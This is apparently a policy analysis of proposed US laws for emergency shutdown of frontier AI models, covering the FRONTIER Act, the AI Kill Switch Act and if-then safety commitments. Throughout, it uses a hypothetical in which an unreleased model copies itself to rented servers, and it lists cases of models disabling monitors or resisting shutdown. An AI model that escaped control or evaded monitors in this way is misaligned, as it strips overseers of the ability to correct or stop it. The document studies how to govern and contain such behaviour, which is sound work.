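The Energy Department has made much more use of an older power, which lets it order power plants to run during an electricity shortage or an emergency from "other causes". In May 2025, days before a coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open for 90 days. It has since renewed the order several times, although Michigan officials disputed that there was an emergency. The older power has a broad trigger and needs only the secretary's signature, and it has become a way to make energy policy. The newer power, which has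 a narrow trigger and needs the president's signature, has not been used. The 90-day limit on orders under the older power did little to stop its use for policy, because the secretary could renew the order alone.

### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a model evading its developer's control.

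The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead, but a secretary who wanted to act early could point to the definition. Congress should make clear which meaning it intends.

The secretary could restrict all or part of a developer's work on a model. An order might stop further training but let customers keep using the model, or it might allow use only with certain safeguards. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a near-copy.

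Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on the Saturday of the Friday case. The process would run like this:

1. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It needs only a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing that there is no time.
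2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing.
3. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application, so by day 40 at the latest. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it.
4. The provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a full written finding.
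5. The final order lasts 90 days, to about day 135. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, and there is no limit on the number of renewals.

The secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so a department that misses the day-45 deadline loses its order. A developer can shorten the timetable by applying for a hearing on day 1, since the secretary must then decide by day 31 and replace the order by day 38.

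The secretary bears the burden of proof, but this gives developers limited protection. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and federal contracting rules use the same phrase to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. The secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own decision.

Before a final order, a judge could hear only a claim that section 8 or the secretary's authority violates the Constitution. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ever rule on whether it was lawful. An administration could therefore delay a release once, by six weeks, without defending its reasons in court. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Violations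 would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill also gives Commerce a reason not to publish its methods for judging these risks. Before the secretary makes the finding for a final order, the department must apply any methods the secretary has published, but it has no such duty if there are none. A deadline for publishing methods would fix this.

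For the Friday case, the main gap is whom the secretary can order. The power covers a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. Copies that run on rented servers without the developer's permission arguably fall outside all three. The order would bind the server companies only if they knowingly acted together with the developer, and they probably didn't. The secretary could make recovering the copies a condition for ending the order, which would push the developer to find them. Congress could more simply let the secretary order any company whose computers are running the model to shut it down.

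#### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any action taken outside it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The sponsors evidently want one predictable process instead of improvised ones, and developers may value this part of the bill most.

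But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting. An administration that used export controls and cited foreign access could argue that the clause did not apply, so the clause might not have stopped the June order against Anthropic. The clause can also hinder the response to a real emergency. If the Commerce Secretary refuses to act, no other official can act on the ground of catastrophic risk, and the president would have to order the secretary to act or replace them.

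#### What may change

Since the bill's introduction, Representative Suhas Subramanyam (D-Va.) has pushed for language on containing models in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He wanted the committee to vote on the bill in September, but Saxena reported that on September 17 Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing.

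Trahan's revised outline of November 19 could also alter section 8, but the changes that Broadband Breakfast and Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, incident reporting, audits and disclosure, and neither mentions emergency orders. No revised bill text had been published by November 26, so the July version is still the best guide to how the power would work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

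Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would require developers to be able to obey a shutdown order before anyone issues one. Within 90 days, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to write a rule requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop a system's inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
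- cut off all users, or only the accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The secretary would have to consider a graduated approach when writing the rule. This approach includes slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure is especially useful because officials will be more willing to act if services such as hospital software keep working.

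This duty has no counterpart in the FRONTIER Act, and Congress could adopt it even if it rejected emergency orders. But the bill that proposes the duty doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown controls. It also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency might face no penalty if it repaired the control in time. A control over the company's own systems also can't stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

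The emergency power applies when the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include any of the following outside structured testing: interference with an instruction to shut a system down, concealment from a monitor, a loss-of-control scenario, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The secretary can then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary acts through the director of CISA and consults the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

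The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify its users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Preserving the weights allows investigators to study the model and the company to restore it if the order turns out to be mistaken.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in effect meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. After notice and a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company that barely meets the bill's $500 million revenue test would owe a year's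 revenue after 25 days.

The order has no time limit and would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. The bill does not require the secretary to lift it when the danger passes, or to tell the company what would end it. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for it. The FRONTIER Act's rules on duration and rescission would work in this bill with few changes.

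Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast. Moran, the Texas Republican behind the incident reporting bill, co-authored Lieu's bill.

### What would set off each power

Neither power depends on a capability threshold. The FRONTIER Act's computing test determines only which developers the act covers. Large developers would have to set and publish their own risk thresholds, but a model that crossed one would not automatically face an order. A high score on a capability test could be evidence for the secretary's finding, and the published methods could include such a test, but the bill comes no closer than that to a capability trigger. The power in the Kill Switch Act depends on what a system has done, regardless of its capabilities.

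*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that three of the four kinds of incident developers must report require no harm, but the government can act only on very large risks. The government would therefore hear about many events it had no power to stop. The table applies the triggers for reporting and for government action to four invented cases.

| Case | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
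|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a released model with weak safeguards could help someone build a biological weapon; nobody has used it that way | The secretary could act after finding a catastrophic risk | No power, because no incident has occurred |
| A released model switches off its monitor for an hour, then obeys a stop command | Probably no power, unless the behavior points to a catastrophic risk | The secretary could order a proportionate response |
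| A released model causes $200 million in unintended damage, and the developer repairs the fault | No power unless a much larger danger remains | The secretary could act, but a shutdown would be hard to call proportionate |
| The Friday case: an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers | The secretary could restrict the developer, but the order may not apply to the copies | Doubtful, because the bill may not cover an unreleased model |

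The Kill Switch Act is better suited to small events that are clearly under way, while the FRONTIER Act is better suited to large dangers that have not yet caused harm. Neither clearly resolves the Friday case.

Congress could pass both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would make shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act easier to challenge. The clause provides that no other law authorizes a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law "expressly refers to this section", and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A company facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was unenforceable because it rested largely on catastrophic risk. Adding the reference to the Kill Switch Act would prevent that argument.

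### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to write a rule and let an official decide when the facts bring it into effect. Supporters of a standby power could cite this if opponents argue that it would hand Congress's lawmaking job to an official. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a law that let the president change a tariff after finding that the existing rate did not make up for differences in production costs at home and abroad. The Court required only that Congress give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow.

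The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), voting six to three to uphold a program in which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service. The dissenters wanted a stricter test. Still, the Court has struck down federal laws for giving agencies too much discretion in only two cases, both in 1935. In one of them, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of certain oil without specifying when he should do so.

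Both AI bills specify what the secretary must find, and the FRONTIER Act gives numbers. The Kill Switch Act refers to a goal the developer did not intend, which is vaguer but probably clear enough to survive a legal challenge.

The major questions doctrine makes an express statutory power more useful. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. A court might well reject an official's reading of an old statute as permission to shut down a model that thousands of businesses use, but a law that expressly lets a secretary suspend a frontier model should meet the requirement.

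Due process is a harder problem because the government normally has to offer a hearing before it deprives a company of its property. In an emergency, though, courts accept a later hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief, the Interior Department had to answer within five days, and the owner could then go to court.

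The Kill Switch Act has similar protections, with an answer within five days and early access to an appeals court. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary 30 days to decide after a hearing request and keeps ordinary claims out of court for up to 45 days. A due process challenge to the FRONTIER Act would probably start with that 45-day wait, although judges don't apply a fixed number of days and the risk of a catastrophe would weigh heavily for the government. Congress could let the district court decide within a week whether to pause a provisional order, which could stay in force in the meantime.

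### What existing emergency laws allow

If the government can already stop a dangerous model, it needs no new power. The three likeliest sources of authority all have significant gaps.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The emergency must concern a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. Three of the justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

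That ruling leaves the power to block transactions in place, so a president might use the act against a foreign company that hosted an escaped model. But the ruling makes it riskier to stretch the act to cover an American company's model on American servers.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, written to deal with shortages, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials and services for national defense. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers in an executive order that required reports from companies training very large models, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president might try to use the allocation power to take computing time away from a dangerous model. But the act is designed to make companies supply things, and using it to stop a company from running its own product would invite a lawsuit.

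Export controls were enough in June, but mainly because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls them a blunt tool for the job. They govern goods and information that cross borders, while frontier models usually stay in the United States and foreign customers reach them over the internet. What counts as an export in that case is unsettled. Lau and colleagues reported in their June roundup that a bipartisan group of four House members asked Commerce for the legal basis of the order, and that a legal technology company with developers in Canada sued. The export control statute also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so section 8 would give developers more protection than they had in June.

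In the Friday case, the developer, the model and the servers could all be American. The government could probably get information under the Defense Production Act, but it would have no clear authority to order a shutdown.

Officials can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. At the end of June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the usual process, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Most developers would probably also cooperate if a model really escaped. But earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to withdraw the company's models because he thought the evidence was weak. Requests stop working when a company disagrees with the government about the danger, which is when a standby power is most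 useful.

Amodei has also proposed mandatory testing for risks including loss of control, which would let governments block high-risk releases. After the June order, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but argued that the process must be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Support for a standby power therefore extends beyond people hostile to the industry.

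### Political misuse

An official who can shut down a model can use that power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this a realistic concern. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a "supply chain risk". The label comes from laws meant to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging government systems.

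Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the designation and found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a separate law. In a June memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, Trump told agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Many readers took this to be about Anthropic. The lawsuit was still going in July, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026).

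Opponents of a new power can fairly cite this as proof that officials will use whatever authority they have. But the government acted entirely under existing laws, so refusing to pass a new one would not have protected Anthropic. The exclusivity clause would not have protected it either, because the Pentagon's stated reason had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Quick access to a judge helped Anthropic, and the FRONTIER Act would give developers less of it. While a provisional order is in force, a developer could go to court only to claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A claim that an order punishes a company for its speech doesn't clearly qualify. A developer in Anthropic's position might therefore have to wait up to 45 days to bring that claim, while Anthropic won its suspension within about three weeks of suing. Congress should add retaliation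 claims to those allowed during a provisional order.

Officials can also use an order to extract promises. In June they at first refused to let Anthropic release its models again unless it guaranteed that nobody would get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Under section 8, an order would have to state from the start the terms for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. This is a good rule, although the secretary writes the terms and could write impossible ones. Sam Altman had a narrower objection to the June arrangements. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes him as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers." Section 8 would openly allow this by letting the secretary restrict a model to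 particular persons.

An administration can also misuse the power by declining to use it against a friendly company. The FRONTIER Act would require an outside assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But only the very largest developers would have such an assessor, and section 8 doesn't require the secretary to respond. Congress could require the secretary to reply to each referral in writing within a few days and send a copy to the committees that receive the emergency orders.

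Requiring a second official to agree would help guard against haste and against false alarms, which are likely to be common if real emergencies are rare. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The grid law's requirement of two signatures is a better model, but both signers belong to the same administration, so it does more to prevent haste than political abuse. A judge is more independent, so Congress could let the secretary act alone for the first two weeks and then require the district court's approval to continue.

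### Powers that nobody uses

Critics of standby powers also argue that they weaken over time. The officials who wrote the procedures leave, and phone numbers change. A developer moves its models to new servers that the old shutdown control doesn't reach. The power may then be useless in an emergency, even if it is still legally valid.

The Emergency Alert System, which lets the president address the whole country through radio and television stations, is some evidence for this. The government first tested it nationally in November 2011, decades after setting up its predecessors. Nearly a fifth of the stations that reported their results had not received the alert. That one test revealed that the system had decayed, or had never worked properly, without anyone knowing. The government fixed many of the faults, and in the next national test, in 2016, about 95 percent of stations received the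 alert.

An AI shutdown power would probably decay faster than that, because developers replace their models every few months and rebuild the systems around them. Once a year, the responsible office could send each developer a mock order to stop a test copy of its current model within a set time and report what went wrong. Officials would practice as well, by drafting the finding and calling the server companies. This would take a few days of staff time and would not interrupt any customer's service. Neither bill requires these drills, but the Kill Switch Act already has the secretary revisit the shutdown rule every year, and the secretary could add a drill then. The FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly reports to Congress, which would otherwise contain little in a quiet year, could include the results.

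A time limit on the power itself would make Congress reconsider it and would limit the damage if the power turned out to be a mistake. Neither bill has one. With a time limit, however, Congress may let the power lapse without meaning to. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major surveillance authority, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. Intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027, but an emergency power over AI models would have no such grace period.

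Leaving renewal to the president has the opposite problem, since the power may never end. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. A sensible middle course would end the power after five years unless Congress renews it, but extend it automatically for one year if a renewal bill is still pending. Orders in force when the power expires would continue until their normal end dates.

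## If-then commitments written into law

An if-then commitment should put safeguards in place before anyone needs an emergency order. The best-known explanation of the idea is Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2023, Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, the nonprofit that publishes time horizons.

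Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he later joined Anthropic's staff. Despite his interest in the outcome, he concluded in the paper that the law should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. The commitment has four parts:

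1. **The dangerous capability**, which he calls a tripwire. The model can coach a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no special expertise. With its help, that person has a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing the weapon.
2. **The test.** The ideal experiment would have one group of volunteers try to build the weapon with the model's help and another try without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless material or questions an expert could answer. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire.
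3. **The safeguard.** The developer may release the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.
4. **The duty to stop.** A developer that can't provide the safeguards may not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

The fourth part usually means pausing development before the model reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests suggest the capability is near.

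If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because the commitments require safeguards soon if a dangerous capability arrives next year and little more than testing if it never arrives. They also give a company's security team a deadline to plan for.

Loss of control fits the if-then pattern less well than weapons do. In the weapons example, the safeguards keep people from misusing or stealing the model. If the danger is that the model itself gets around its safeguards, a test also has to show how the model will behave. Karnofsky expected to extend the framework to other dangers, and proposed six candidate capabilities in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

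He thinks if-then commitments suit dangers where prevention is feasible and matters more than response. The Friday case, where copies of an unreleased model spread to rented servers, seems to be one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use almost the same scenario to ask what a government would need in a crisis. In their pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated. None of the 12 had a substitute, so lacking any one could defeat the whole response. The number is rough, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had identified, each at most twice. It still suggests that a government would struggle to catch up once a model had escaped.

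### How the voluntary versions have held up

By late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of if-then commitments, and sixteen companies had promised to have one by early 2025. Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

#### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 no longer includes the pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might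 otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

The new policy turned some of the strictest safeguards, including a high standard for protecting model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively, but it found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

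Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed whether the old pledge was ever unconditional. The old policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but this was an exception, and most readers would have taken the pledge to mean that the company would pause.

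Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company dropped the duty to stop just as it was losing confidence that it was below the threshold. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the company changed the policy to avoid a pause, because it may have been planning the rewrite for months.

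The episode shows that a company can rewrite its own commitment at any time. Anthropic issued four more versions by July 8, making five in less than five months, and at least two of them changed or reworded a capability threshold. Some of those changes were probably improvements. In April, for example, the company explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity.

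Anthropic may still pause despite the change. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported the same month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments and did not promise to keep them.

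#### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for hacking ability. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating, and on September 3 it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

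Shortly before a major launch, OpenAI announced that its flagship model had reached the threshold for the most serious level in its policy, and it restricted the product as a result. A company that did not take its policy seriously would have found a reason to rate the model lower.

However, the response was milder than the framework's first version might suggest. Under the text Karnofsky quoted in 2024, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards applied. The April 2025 version allows work on a Critical model to continue if the safeguards during development are good enough. OpenAI decided that they were, and the first release came 27 days after the first warning.

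The Astra episode doesn't show how OpenAI would behave if its framework called for a long and expensive halt. It also can't show how much of the company's caution came from the framework, because OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which had led it to pause some training for two weeks. OpenAI itself chose the test, judged the result and decided which safeguards were enough. Those safeguards mainly limit what customers can ask the model to do, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI could stop Astra if the model acted on its own.

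### Three depths of law

Congress can require developers to keep their own if-then commitments, have a regulator set minimum standards for them, or write the commitments into the statute itself. The table compares how each option would work.

| Text | Who decides the "if" and the "then" | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can a developer rewrite its own "if"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The developer | No required outside audit; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes a reason within 30 days |
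| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The developer | A state office receives filings; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | The developer | A yearly outside auditor, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers | $1 million a day | Yes, if it publishes a reason within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3 | The developer, above a federal minimum | The same auditors | Probably the same | Only above the minimum |
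| Threshold and response in the statute | Congress | Whoever Congress names | Whatever Congress sets | No |

#### Publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous models, its safeguards, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the developer's oversight. Illinois modeled SB 315 on SB 53, and New York's final text also largely follows it.

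The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has a similar duty for companies that meet its spending and revenue tests. It requires the framework to identify thresholds and explain how the developer checks its models against them. But the list of required contents doesn't include the safeguard that goes with each threshold. The list refers to "such mitigation", though no earlier item requires any. The bill's definition of a framework does mention mitigating risks, so a court could infer the requirement. Still, a developer could publish clear thresholds with very vague safeguards, so Congress should add the safeguard for each threshold to the list.

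These laws make it illegal for companies to break their own safety commitments, but somebody still has to interpret those commitments, and the company that wrote them knows the most about what they mean. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. Those safeguards concerned models that deceive or sabotage their developers, so the dispute was about loss of control. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

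The rules on changing a framework are weak. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that makes a major change has up to 30 days afterward to publish its reasons. It could raise a threshold, cross the old one the next day and explain the change weeks later. Requiring notice 30 days before the change takes effect would add almost no burden for the developer and would give the responsible office time to object.

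#### The auditors

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside check. Under the first, every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to determine whether it had substantially followed its framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor would check only compliance with the framework, so a developer whose framework called for one easy test a year would pass by running that test.

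For the few very large developers, independent verification organizations would judge whether the framework is adequate. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these private assessors after checking their methods and their independence from the industry. They would report at least every six months and would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, including the one in the Friday case.

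The standard they apply is permissive. A developer meets it if its model's benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. To take invented numbers, a model that will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Most people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster that size. A cap on the probability of the worst outcomes would fix this, although assessors would have trouble estimating that probability.

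An assessor can recommend changes, and the developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or plans to do in response. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, which the developer must include in a report to the Under Secretary. The bill sets fines for refusing access, failing to respond or failing to publish, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, a developer could reply that it plans to do nothing.

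Assessors have mixed incentives. The bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless clear and convincing evidence shows they committed willful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms would take the work. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This should encourage assessors to report problems frankly, and perhaps to report some that don't exist.

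The requirement would also probably not apply until at least 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an assessor within a year after the first assessor with spare capacity got a license. The requirement would never apply if the Under Secretary licensed no assessors.

#### Minimum content that a regulator sets

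Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering each item on the bill's list, and would require an annual review. The Under Secretary could use this power to require every framework to include a loss-of-control threshold, a specified kind of test and a minimum response.

The timing is sensible because developers would not have to publish a framework until a year after enactment, and the minimum should exist by then. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, as CISA did with its hacking reports, developers would still have to publish a framework that meets the requirements listed in the statute.

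Section 4 requires a framework to satisfy the list in that section and sets fines for violating "this section", but it doesn't expressly require a framework to satisfy the rules under section 3. A developer could therefore argue that it can't be fined for ignoring the federal minimum. Courts would probably read the two sections together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

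The EU's system comes fairly close to this middle depth. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Developers that sign the code define risk levels by what a model can do and promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They choose the levels themselves, but a regulator can challenge the choice.

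Amodei (2026) now proposes something stronger for the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, sets out five principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI, under one of them a qualified agency, perhaps CAISI, would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or release a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

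Another of Amodei's principles concerns AI systems that build their successors. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. This if-then rule is attractive because an inspector could check compliance by counting days, although someone would still have to define "much more capable". Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026) finds hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The difference may show why Amodei wants a law, since a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals.

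#### A threshold and response in the statute

No state or federal law in the United States appears to name a dangerous AI capability and specify the required response to it. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill barring developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, included a similar ban, but the final version left it out. Both bans relied on a general standard of reasonable care and did not name a specific capability. Representative Khanna's planned bill on models capable of recursive self-improvement would be closer to an if-then law.

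Banking has had a law of this kind since 1991, when Congress required regulators to sort banks by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If a bank's capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days. Congress adopted the rule because regulators in the 1980s had let failing savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the losses larger.

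The rule made it harder for regulators to excuse delay, but hundreds of banks still failed after 2008. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank's other problems are well advanced. An AI threshold based on damage already done would have the same weakness. Regulators had also measured bank capital for decades before Congress wrote the rule, but nobody has an equally settled measure for loss of control.

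### A model clause for loss of control

A statutory clause could avoid part of the measurement problem by basing the "if" on the access a developer gives a model, as Stix and colleagues' playbook suggests, and the "then" on something an inspector can watch. Here is one attempt in two sentences:

> A large frontier developer may not let a frontier model act on the open internet without a person approving each action if the model can also reach its own weights or the controls that monitor and stop it. This ban does not apply if a licensed verification organization has shown within the past 90 days that the developer can, within one hour, find and stop test copies hidden on computers the developer owns or rents. If the developer fails such a test, or learns of a copy of the model that it cannot stop, it shall end all such access for that model within 24 hours and may restore it only after passing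 a new test.

The test is a drill in which the assessor starts several harmless copies in places the developer's staff don't know about, then times how long the staff take to find and stop them. In the Friday case, a developer that couldn't find real copies would quite likely have failed the drill, and the model would not have had the access that made escape easy. If the model had escaped anyway with a stolen password, the developer would have had to cut its access by Saturday evening. That would have kept more copies from leaving, but an emergency order would still have been needed to deal with those already out.

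The hardest phrase to define is "the controls that monitor and stop it". A coding agent that edits a software library might indirectly change a monitor that uses the library, and lawyers could argue about whether this counts as reaching the controls, so a regulator would need to publish examples. "A person approving each action" is a weak safeguard if an engineer clicks "yes" 400 times an hour, so the rules should require that the person can see what the action does and has time to refuse.

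Anyone can run a model whose weights are published, so its developer always knows of copies it can't stop. The phrase "a copy of the model that it cannot stop" would therefore bar the developer from giving that model broad access on its own systems. Karnofsky sees a case for barring the open release of models that have crossed a tripwire, but he also points to the large benefits of open models. A clause about internal access is a poor place to settle that dispute, so Congress should exempt copies that other people run from published weights.

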